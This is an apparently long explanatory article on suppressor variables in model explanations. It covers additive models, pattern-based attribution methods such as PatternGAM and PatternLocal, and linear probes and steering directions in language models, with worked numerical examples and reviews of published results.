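A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

g(prediction) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … .

For a yes-or-no target, the prediction is a probability and g converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features. People often call GAMs interpretable because a plot of each feature's curve shows how the prediction changes with that feature.

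The curves have the same problem as weights. Suppose the target is s and the two channels are x₁ = s + d² and x₂ = d, with s and d independent. The best model is x₁ − x₂², so the curve for x₂ is a steep upside-down parabola. Someone reading the plot would conclude that extreme values of x₂ go with low values of s, but the two are unrelated.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, correct this by calculating the covariance between each curve and the model's total:

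aⱼ = Cov(fⱼ(xⱼ), total) / Var(total).

In the example, the total is s, which has no covariance with −d², so x₂ gets a score of zero. Using the curve instead of the raw feature also preserves nonlinear relationships. If both very low and very high body temperatures raise the risk of death, temperature itself may not covary with the predicted risk, but its U-shaped curve will.

These scores are hard to compare because a curve can have any scale. A model may give a nearly flat curve to an informative feature if other features already provide the same information, and the covariance will then be tiny. PatternGAM therefore refits each curve separately, using logistic regression with that curve as the only input:

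new curve = b × old curve + c.

If the curve has no covariance with the class, b is zero and the new curve is flat. If the curve has the wrong direction, b is negative and flips it. The procedure takes little compute because it needs only one covariance and one small regression per feature.

Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to predictions of death from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and describe three kinds of features for which the original and PatternGAM curves disagree. The first kind predicts death on its own, but the model hardly uses it because of the other features. The second, a classical suppressor, is not informative about death, but the model uses it anyway. The third, a negative suppressor, is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. A doctor who read the original curves would overlook the first, overrate the second and misread the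 direction of the third. Clark and colleagues also separated information about the target from suppression in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending.

On the tetromino benchmark, Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of a GAM. They scored the maps with a new version of the earth mover's distance that doesn't penalise a map for missing some informative pixels. The correct attributions for the hospital and court data are unknown, so those examples can only illustrate the method.

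Refitting can stretch, shrink or flip a curve, but it can't otherwise change its shape. If a feature carries some signal and also helps to cancel noise, its curve combines the two effects, and the refitted curve keeps the bend that came from cancelling noise. An exactly flat curve stays flat, even if the feature is informative.

The curves can also be arbitrary. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different training algorithms for GAMs can produce contradictory models that are equally accurate. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways the data fail to determine the curves, and recommends restraint in calling such models interpretable. For instance, if x₂ always equals x₁², we can add x₁² to the first curve and subtract x₂ from the second without changing any prediction.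 This can change PatternGAM's scores, because they depend on the curves, but it would not change an ordinary activation pattern, which depends only on the output and the data.

For polynomial models, which can include products of features, Clark and colleagues propose a related method called PatternQLR. The three-feature example suggests why this could work. Multiplying out its score gives four terms:

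(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃².

If we apply the covariance formula to each term, x₁x₂ gets a score of 1 and the three terms that contain the heartbeat channel get exactly zero. The covariance therefore identifies the informative pair, which no test of single features could do. The difficulty is the number of terms. A 64 × 64 image has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels.

### PatternLocal: a pattern for one neighbourhood

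A deep network does not come in separate terms, but a linear model can approximate it close to any one input. PatternLocal, the method that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes, converts the weights of that local model into a pattern. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the network around the input, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient. Call its weights w.
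2. Apply those weights to the training data, which gives an output ỹ for each example.
3. Regress each feature on ỹ, giving more influence to examples that are close to the input.

A function called a kernel determines how quickly an example's influence falls with its distance from the input. The result is

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use the kernel's weighting and λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate. The regression uses ỹ instead of the true labels because the aim is to explain the network, not the task. The formula also requires subtracting the weighted averages of the features and of ỹ first. Without that step, a very narrow kernel would simply return the input itself, up to scale.

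For the input (4, −5, 3) in the three-feature example, the gradient was (−2, 1, 3), with the largest entry on the heartbeat channel. The gradient in this example always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. If d has variance v, the ordinary covariances of x₃ with x₁, x₂ and x₃ are v, −v and v, so

Cov(x₃, ỹ) = v(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0.

The same calculation gives w₁ for the first feature and w₂ for the second. The corrected scores are therefore proportional to (−2, 1, 0), so the heartbeat channel's score is now zero.

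The paper presents this result as true for any kernel that depends only on distance. But its derivation, including the longer version in the supplement, uses the covariances of the whole dataset, as if every example had the same influence. The kernel changes these covariances. With a Gaussian kernel of width h, the influence of an example at distance r is exp(−r²/2h²), and the weighted data are again Gaussian, with the covariance matrix

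(Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by w gives

Cov(x₃, ỹ) = (w₃/h²) / (1/v + (3 + 1/v)/h² + 1/h⁴).

This is zero only if w₃ is zero or the kernel is infinitely wide. The table shows the scores when the heartbeat has a variance of 9, scaled so that the first score is always −2.

| Kernel width h | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (heartbeat only) |
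|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.45 | 2.20 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 30 | −2 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Infinite | −2 | 1 | 0 |

With a very narrow kernel, PatternLocal returns almost exactly the gradient it was meant to correct. Within its tiny neighbourhood, the kernel makes all the features vary by about the same amount and nearly independently, which makes the pattern proportional to the weights. The kernel has to be several times wider than the heartbeat's standard deviation of 3 to remove most of the suppressor's score. In the paper's own simulation, the suppressor's average score was close to zero, as it would be with a wide kernel.

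With a wide kernel, the explanation can still differ between inputs because w comes from the network's behaviour near each input, but the covariances describe the dataset as a whole. If a distractor affects the features differently in different kinds of examples, a wide kernel averages over these differences, while a narrow one leaves the suppressor in the explanation.

### Results for PatternLocal

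On the tetromino images, PatternLocal was clearly better than the other methods in the XOR task and in the moved-or-rotated task on white noise. In the moved-or-rotated task on smoothed noise, it was much better than the other attribution methods, but the two edge filters matched or beat it.

Another experiment tests suppression more directly. The researchers kept the signal strength in the XOR task fixed and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise, which made background pixels more useful for cancelling noise. The other methods' maps got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about equally good. We would expect this if PatternLocal removes the effect of suppressors, rather than being better at the task for some unrelated reason.

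These results depended on tuning the settings against the known answer. For PatternLocal, the search covered kernel widths from 0.5 to 30 and different penalties and kernel shapes. Each search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. Without a known answer, a user would have to choose the width some other way, and the three-feature example shows how much that choice can matter.

The results for brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. There were only 2,500 training images of 16,384 pixels each, so the researchers grouped neighbouring pixels into segments and gave each segment one score. They compared the maps first with all the scores and then with only those above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). In the table, lower numbers are better.

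| Method | Earth mover's distance, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Earth mover's distance, top scores | Share outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |

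With all the scores, PatternLocal was the second worst of nine methods on both measures, ahead of only LIME. With only the top scores, it had the best earth mover's distance, but 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied greatly between images.

The paper argues that the second comparison is more realistic because people look mainly at the most important regions. That is reasonable, and segments larger than the lesions will always place some importance outside them. But the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong. The comparison with LIME is more convincing, since PatternLocal starts from the same kind of local model and did better on every measure in the table, though only slightly when all the scores were counted.

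The final version of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* adds a test on EEG recordings of imagined movements and reports that the resulting explanations are physiologically plausible. This is weaker evidence than a test with a planted signal, where the signal's true location is known.

### Whitening the features before training

Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of equal variance. Its symmetric form multiplies the list of features by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. This takes little computation for a few features, but the amount grows quickly with their number, since an image with 4,096 pixels has a covariance matrix of nearly 17 million entries.

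The two-feature analysis showed that whitening can leave a suppressor with a substantial weight. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* also tested whitening on 8 × 8-pixel tetromino images with smoothed backgrounds. The researchers applied five transformations to the data, trained a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network on each version, and calculated maps with 16 attribution methods.

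The three transformations that worked best are closely related, and all keep the new pixels similar to the old ones. Averaged over tasks and attribution methods, they made the maps nearly as good as those for white noise. But the improvement was inconsistent, and some attribution methods gained little. Cholesky whitening helped less. It leaves the first pixel unchanged and removes from each later pixel whatever can be predicted from the earlier ones, so the result depends on pixel order. The researchers tried only one order, row by row from the top left.

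The fifth transformation, partial regression, replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict. It was one of the two least effective on images, but it was the only one of the five, as the researchers applied them, that gave the suppressor a weight of zero in the two-feature problem. They note that this result doesn't hold for larger numbers of features.

Even with two features, the success is of limited use. In the heartbeat example, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂, which is exactly the signal, and x₂ with 0.1d − 0.9s. The first new feature is sufficient, so a model gives the second a weight of zero. But the second is no longer a heartbeat recording and has a correlation of −0.95 with the signal, so its zero weight is no evidence of where the signal was in the original channels.

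All forms of whitening have this problem to some degree, because they turn each feature into a mixture of the original ones. Drawing a whitened pixel's high score at the original pixel's position is accurate only if that pixel dominates the mixture. The paper also explains why whitening can't offer general protection. If the data contain more independent signals and noise sources than features, whitening inevitably mixes informative and uninformative parts. It also removes only linear relationships, so in nonlinear tasks the new features can still depend on each other.

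### Representative data and aligned features

All four methods estimate relationships between features from data, so a feature has to mean the same thing in every example. Age and blood pressure do, so PatternGAM suits medical records. Pixels do if the images are aligned, as brain scans usually are once fitted to a standard template. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next, so its covariance with the output is little evidence about either. The moved or rotated tetrominoes have this problem too, which may partly explain why the edge filters did so well on them.

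PatternNet is less sensitive to misalignment in the early layers of an image network. A convolutional unit applies the same small filter at every position, so its inputs are positions within a patch, and these keep the same relation to the filter wherever the patch is. But PatternNet requires access to the network's internals. PatternLocal requires access only to the network's outputs, but it needs enough training examples near each input. This can be a serious obstacle when data are scarce or privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing them.

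The data also have to come from the situation the explanation is about. Suppose we trained the heartbeat classifier, x₁ − x₂, on the original recordings but calculate its pattern from a new session in which better shielding keeps the heartbeat out of the first channel. Then x₁ = s and x₂ = d, so the classifier's output is s − d. With the same variances as before, the pattern changes from (1, 0) to (0.1, −0.9). This is correct for the new session, where the output is mostly heartbeat, but it would mislead us about what the classifier extracted from the original recordings.

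## Reading the weights of linear probes inside neural networks

Most examples so far have used features that people can name, such as pixels or electrodes. A linear probe instead uses the hidden activations of a neural network as its features. Some researchers add a probe's weights to these activations to change the network's behaviour, so misreading the weights can affect what people do to a network as well as what they believe about it.

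### How to train a probe and what its accuracy shows

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of statements. The researcher runs the model on many true and false statements and records the activations h₁, h₂, … at one layer, often at the last token (a word or piece of a word). There are usually several thousand of these numbers. The probe is often a logistic regression:

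probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))).

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, leaving the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) explains that researchers take high accuracy as evidence that the model learned the property as a by-product of its original training.

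High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the network's later layers use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information the model could use. In the experiments of *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), language models answered whether one thing causes another, and then answered the same question with cause and effect swapped. A probe could read the direction of causation from the hidden activations even though the models' yes-or-no answers did not express it.

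The probe's weight vector has one entry per coordinate of the hidden layer, so it defines a direction in activation space. The probe's score rises fastest in that direction, which is why people call it the concept's direction, but the activations may shift in a different direction when the concept is present.

### A large weight on an uninformative coordinate

The suppression argument applies unchanged to probes, because hidden activations are correlated. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a network that represents truth and an unrelated feature along separate directions that are not at right angles. They note that this may be typical if networks represent more features than they have coordinates.

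Here is an invented example with two coordinates:

h₁ = t + f + e

h₂ = f

The value of t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and both are equally common. The unrelated feature f, which could be how formal the wording is, has a variance of 4, and the noise e has a variance of 1. All three are independent, so h₂ contains no information about whether a statement is true.

The difference in means between true and false statements is (2, 0). Among statements with the same truth value, h₁ has a variance of 5, h₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. A discriminant probe multiplies the inverse of this covariance matrix by the difference in means, which gives

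w₁ = 4 × 2 / (5 × 4 − 4²) = 2

w₂ = −4 × 2 / (5 × 4 − 4²) = −2.

The two weights are equal in size, but only h₁ reflects whether the statement is true. The probe uses h₂ to remove formality from h₁, which raises its accuracy from 67% to 84%. A large weight on a coordinate is therefore not evidence that the coordinate represents the concept.

### Detecting a concept and shifting with it

As noted earlier, the activation pattern of a discriminant classifier is proportional to the difference in means. To derive this, let δ be the difference in means and Σ_W the covariance matrix within the classes, so that the weights are w = Σ_W⁻¹δ. The covariance matrix of both classes together is

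Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ,

where p is the share of examples with the concept. Multiplying by the weights gives

Σw = δ + p(1 − p)(δᵀw)δ = [1 + p(1 − p)(δᵀw)]δ.

The expression in square brackets is a positive number, so the pattern points along δ. In the example, p is ½ and δᵀw is 4, so the pattern is 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0) before rescaling.

The activations shift along δ, the difference between the class means. The best direction for detecting the concept is Σ_W⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, and it generally differs from δ. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression also finds the direction Σ_W⁻¹δ if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and there is unlimited data. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated Σ_W has no inverse and real probes need a penalty, so their directions match Σ_W⁻¹δ only approximately.

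The distinction matters when someone adds a direction to the activations. The average false statement is at (−1, 0) and the average true one is at (1, 0). Adding (1, −1), a multiple of the probe's weights, moves the false statement to (0, −1). The probe's score is proportional to h₁ − h₂, which is 1 at both (0, −1) and (1, 0), so the altered activation gets the same score as an average true statement. But h₁ has moved only halfway to the true average, and h₂ has fallen by half a standard deviation, as if the wording had become less formal. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), instead moves the false statement to (1, 0).

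### Concept activation vectors

Researchers who study image networks usually call a probe's weight vector a concept activation vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced these vectors along with TCAV, a method for testing whether a concept affects a network's decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters to a network's score for "doctor".

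TCAV takes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the class score with respect to the hidden activations. A positive dot product means that moving the activations along the vector would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the dot product is positive, and a score of about 0.5 means that the concept has little influence.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) replaced the probe's weights with an activation pattern. For a concept that is either present or absent, this pattern is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. The paper first showed the problem with using the probe's weights in a two-dimensional example, where a classifier has weights (1, −1) and a concept shifts the activations along (1, 1). The concept doesn't affect the classifier's output because the two changes cancel.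 The sensitivity computed from the pattern was zero whatever the direction of the noise, while the sensitivity computed from the probe's weights varied with it.

They then used artificial pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or the wings. The other parts were random, so a network had to rely on the defining part, and the correct TCAV scores were the most extreme possible. The patterns gave these scores with all three networks tested. The probes' weights did so with only one network and gave weaker scores with the other two.

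Pahde and colleagues also compared the vectors with the change in activations caused by adding a concept to an image. The patterns matched this change better than the weights did in every layer they tested, but the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The first result is expected, because the difference in means estimates the average of these changes. They accept that weights may be better for detecting a concept.

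In a practical test, the researchers retrained networks to ignore a timestamp that appeared only on some pictures of skin cancer, by penalizing sensitivity to the timestamp's vector. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, accuracy on pictures that all had the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% when the vector was the pattern, and to at most 60% when it was the weights of any of four kinds of linear model. But accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern, and hardly changed with the weights. Removing the pattern may also have removed something useful that was correlated with the timestamp.

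Like other activation patterns, the difference in means mixes concepts that tend to occur together, such as "beard" and "man". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes a method for separating such concepts, starting from pattern-based vectors.

### Changing what a model treats as true

Marks and Tegmark tested both kinds of direction in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from 2023. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", then had the model label statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. While the model processed a false statement, they added the probe's direction to a small group of hidden activations near its end. In the table, 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones.

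| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

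The difference in means had a much larger effect than logistic regression in the 13-billion-parameter model, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap in effect was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers instead tried to make that model treat true statements as false, logistic regression trained on true and false statements scored between 0.96 and 1.02, and the difference in means scored between 0.89 and 1.03.

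The last row shows why steering well is not enough reason to call a direction "truth". The direction in that row comes from text that was merely likely or unlikely, and probes trained on it were poor at recognising truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction steered well because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text.

The comparison also uses pushes of different lengths, so some of the advantage of the difference in means may come from its longer push. Marks and Tegmark made each push just long enough for the probe to score the average false statement like the average true one. For logistic regression, this push is the projection of δ onto the weights, so its length is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. In the two-coordinate example, the push along the weights has a length of 1.41, compared with 2 for the difference in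 means.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a different intervention, reflecting each activation across a hyperplane perpendicular to the probe's direction. Here too, the difference in means influenced the models' behaviour more than logistic regression or discriminant probes did. But if the classes are balanced, reflection moves the average activation of each class by the same projection of δ, so the problem of scale remains.

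*MURANO*, a 2026 paper presenting software for such experiments, reproduced the difference-in-means intervention on the 13-billion-parameter model. Its probe accuracies were within about 11 percentage points of the originals.

### Belrose's argument for the difference in means

In a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose gave a theoretical reason to edit concepts with the difference in means. We don't know how the later layers of a network read a concept. Suppose they compute some weighted sum β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + …, and that this sum predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant guess would. Belrose proved that β must then have a positive product with δ:

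β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂ + … > 0.

If the product were zero or negative, the sum would on average be no higher for examples with the concept than for those without it. Under the usual measures of error, such a sum can't predict the concept better than a constant guess.

Adding δ to the activations therefore always moves the unknown sum in the intended direction. Any other direction has a part at right angles to δ, and the assumption does not constrain how β relates to that part. In the two-coordinate example, the later layers might compute h₁ + 3h₂. Adding (2, 0) would raise the sum by 2, but adding (1, −1) would lower it by 2. Belrose concludes that the difference in means is the best direction in the worst case.

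Real networks may be far from this worst case, in which the later layers compute h₁ + 3h₂. That sum is a very poor detector of truth, because formality makes up most of its variation. If the later layers instead compute h₁ − h₂, as the best probe does, a push along the probe's weights changes h₁ − h₂ 1.41 times as much as an equally long push along δ. The argument also assumes that the network reads the concept linearly.

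The case for the difference in means is stronger when the aim is to erase a concept. If the average activations of the two classes are equal, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. In the example, removing the component along δ leaves only h₂, which contains no information about truth. Removing the component along the probe's weights leaves h₁ + h₂, from which a new probe could still classify 60% of statements correctly. A second EleutherAI post extends the argument about editing to this kind of erasure.

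### An inverse covariance between measuring and changing

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found a related link at the output of a language model. To choose the next word, the model multiplies its final activation h by a vector g for each word in its vocabulary. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

h · (g_queen − g_king).

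The difference between the word vectors acts as the weights of a probe for the concept "female rather than male". Adding this difference to h would raise the log-odds but might also change unrelated concepts, such as whether the next word is English or French.

To avoid this, Park and colleagues define a geometry in which concepts that can vary freely of each other have directions at right angles. In the version that they use for real models, the link is

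direction that changes the concept = Σ_g⁻¹ × direction that measures it,

where Σ_g is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary.

Suppose two word-vector coordinates have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. One concept has the measuring direction (1, 0), and an unrelated concept has (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both concepts by 1. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse covariance gives (1, −1). Adding this vector instead raises the log-odds of the first concept by 1 and leaves those of the second unchanged.

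For ordinary probes, multiplying the shift by the inverse covariance of the activations gives the weights. Here, multiplying the measuring direction, which corresponds to the weights, by the inverse covariance of the word vectors gives the shift. The formulas don't contradict each other because they use different covariance matrices. They would agree if one matrix were proportional to the inverse of the other, but this isn't guaranteed.

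Park and colleagues reported experiments with LLaMA-2 that supported their account. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that the right angles reported in this line of work appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Right angles are therefore weak evidence that the geometry captures how concepts relate. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), many papers justify using probes and steering by simply assuming that concepts have linear directions.

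### Comparisons on newer language models

The most direct recent test is by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They point out that earlier studies compared only two fixed directions. One of these studies was AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where probes and the difference in means could detect concepts equally well but had different effects when used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole range of directions:

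w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ,

where λ works like the penalty in ridge regression, so a small λ gives a discriminant probe and a very large one gives the difference in means. In the two-coordinate example, the direction is (1, −1) for λ = 0, (1, −0.5) for λ = 4, and close to (1, 0) for a very large λ.

The experiments used three language models, each with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, and two concepts: whether an answer to a question is true, and whether a review is positive. They compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly.

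Detection was best when λ was near τ, the average variance per coordinate within the classes. A random text with the concept then had a 96–98% chance of scoring higher than one without it, compared with 60–89% when using the difference in means. Steering worked best at larger values of λ, where the direction is closer to the difference in means, for both concepts in all three models.

The table shows steering effects relative to that of the difference in means, so a value of 1 means the two are equally strong. The researchers chose the best λ on one part of the data and measured its effect on another. In the main experiment, the steering prompts differed from the texts used to find the directions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with matched texts.

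| Concept and model | λ = τ, main | λ = τ, matched | Best λ, main | Best λ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truth, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In most cases, a direction that was good for detection was much worse for steering than the difference in means. The main exception was truth in Gemma with matched texts, where the difference in means had lost about two-thirds of its effect. A direction between the two extremes was sometimes clearly better than either, but this depended on the texts.

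Geometry explains much of the pattern. The cosine between the direction at λ = τ and the difference in means, δ, was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of a push along that direction was perpendicular to δ. With side effects held equal, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which was not enough to compensate.

The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether a model lacks a correct answer to a question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline more of the questions that they would otherwise have answered wrongly and inconsistently. The increase in Llama was 44 percentage points with the difference in means and 32 with the probe. It was 30 and 28 in Qwen, and 18 with both in Gemma.

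Other 2026 studies also found that a direction that detects something well may not steer it well. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated real from made-up content, but the direction that changed the models' behaviour was a mediocre detector. The cosine between the two was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. For output format, however, a single direction worked almost perfectly for both detection and steering. According to the study, the angle between the directions doesn't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered, partly because many different directions can detect the same thing.

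In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for the values a text emphasises were almost at right angles to the directions meant for steering those values, with an average absolute cosine below 0.04 across the layers tested. However, some of the study's evidence for control comes from written persona prompts, which don't test the directions themselves.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in 15 combinations of model and concept that detect the concept well but push the model's behaviour the opposite way when used for steering. Reversing the sign of such directions improved one steering method by up to 138%. The sum h₁ + 3h₂ shows one way a probe's weights could produce this reversal. If the difference in means also produces it, the network can't be reading the concept the way Belrose's argument assumes.

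Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, which requires different rules for weights and shifts. If a linear map M turns the first model's activations into the second's, a shift δ becomes Mδ. Weights must change in the opposite way to keep the score the same, just as a feature's weight must be divided by ten when the feature is multiplied by ten. The researchers therefore transferred weights with a separate map fitted in the reverse direction.

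The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance detection performance of the second model's own probe. The transferred differences in means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. These percentages measure different things, and the 12 comparisons use the same three models. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than the neutral texts used to create the maps, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

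## Association with the target, use by the model, and cause

In the heartbeat example, the channel that records only the heartbeat has a weight of −1 in the best classifier and a covariance of 0 with the signal. Both numbers are correct, but researchers disagree about which one measures the channel's importance. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that a non-zero score should imply an association with the target. Others think a score should describe what the model does with its inputs, including suppressors.

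### The case for requiring association

People often check a model by comparing its attributions with what an expert knows. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis if the attribution map highlights suspicious tissue, and distrust it otherwise. But suppose a disease is related to blood pressure and not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would adjust blood pressure for age, so an attribution method could give age a high score. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might then reject the model because of a sensible correction. Clark and colleagues call this "unfair model rejection".

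Attributions are also supposed to reveal faults in the training data, such as a watermark that appears mainly in one class. The right response to a high score depends on its cause. Preventing a model from using a watermark that predicts the class should improve its performance on new pictures, but preventing it from using a suppressor, such as lighting that varies equally in both classes, may make its performance worse. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method can't help find confounders if it doesn't even separate features associated with the target from those that aren't.

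A third use is to choose what to change. A bank may advise a rejected applicant to increase their salary, and an intensive care unit may look for a treatment that would lower a patient's predicted risk of death. Changing a suppressor can lower the predicted risk without lowering the real risk. A feature's association with the target is not enough either, because treating a symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

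Researchers hope attributions will suggest new hypotheses, for example about which genes contribute to a disease. But a gene whose measured level reflects only how well the laboratory preserved the sample could get a high score because it helps the model correct the other measurements, and a follow-up study of that gene would waste time.

A feature can cause the target without being associated with it, so Haufe and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that association is necessary for all these purposes. In the earlier assembly-line example, intelligence affected the number of mistakes in two opposite ways that cancelled exactly, so it was uncorrelated with mistakes. A method that required association would miss that cause. Such exact cancellation is probably rare, but interactions between features create a similar problem and are much more common.

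### The model does use the suppressor

An auditor may want to know what a model does, regardless of the facts about the world. Suppose the two heartbeat channels read 4 and 3, so the classifier outputs 1. If only the second reading changes, to 5, the output becomes −1 and the decision flips. An auditor given a report that assigned the second channel zero importance would miss this, and would also miss the risk that a faulty sensor could change the model's decisions.

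Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give this view a causal basis. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, distinct from the real properties those inputs describe. To find an input's effect, they set it to a value and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, which leads to the marginal version of SHAP. The conditional version also adjusts the other inputs to fit the known one, so it can give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ is always equal to x₁. When both are 1, the marginal version gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0, while the conditional version gives each 0.25.

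Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, but the conditional version still gave BMI importance because BMI correlates with the inputs. They use two experiments to argue that neither version is right in general.

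The first experiment used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. For each applicant, the researchers replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal scores than when they followed the conditional scores. In the second experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. With a lasso model, the conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. The marginal scores also did better when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads the weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while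 preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

The loan experiment measures success by the model's own output, so it favours the version that describes the model. It doesn't show that anyone's real risk of default would fall. Both versions gave the suppressor a non-zero score in the earlier two-feature example, so neither solves the suppressor problem. Chen and colleagues use "true to the data" to mean taking account of the correlations between features, which is different from requiring an association with the target.

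Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses. Their reply concerns people who also need to know why the model uses them, such as a regulator who finds a non-zero weight on sex or race in a hiring model. Here is an invented case. A hiring test measures ability, but some of its questions favour one group:

test = ability + group,

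where group is 1 or −1 and ability doesn't depend on it. A model that computes test − group recovers ability exactly. The group variable has as large a weight as the test, but equally able people get the same score whichever group they belong to. If the auditor objected to the weight and had the variable removed, the model would have to rely on the test alone and would favour one group.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) show in *Null importance* that common definitions of fairness differ similarly, because each requires the protected attribute to be irrelevant in a different sense. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, and the model above satisfies it. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar predictions, which they interpret as a zero gradient with respect to the attribute. The same model is unfair by that standard.

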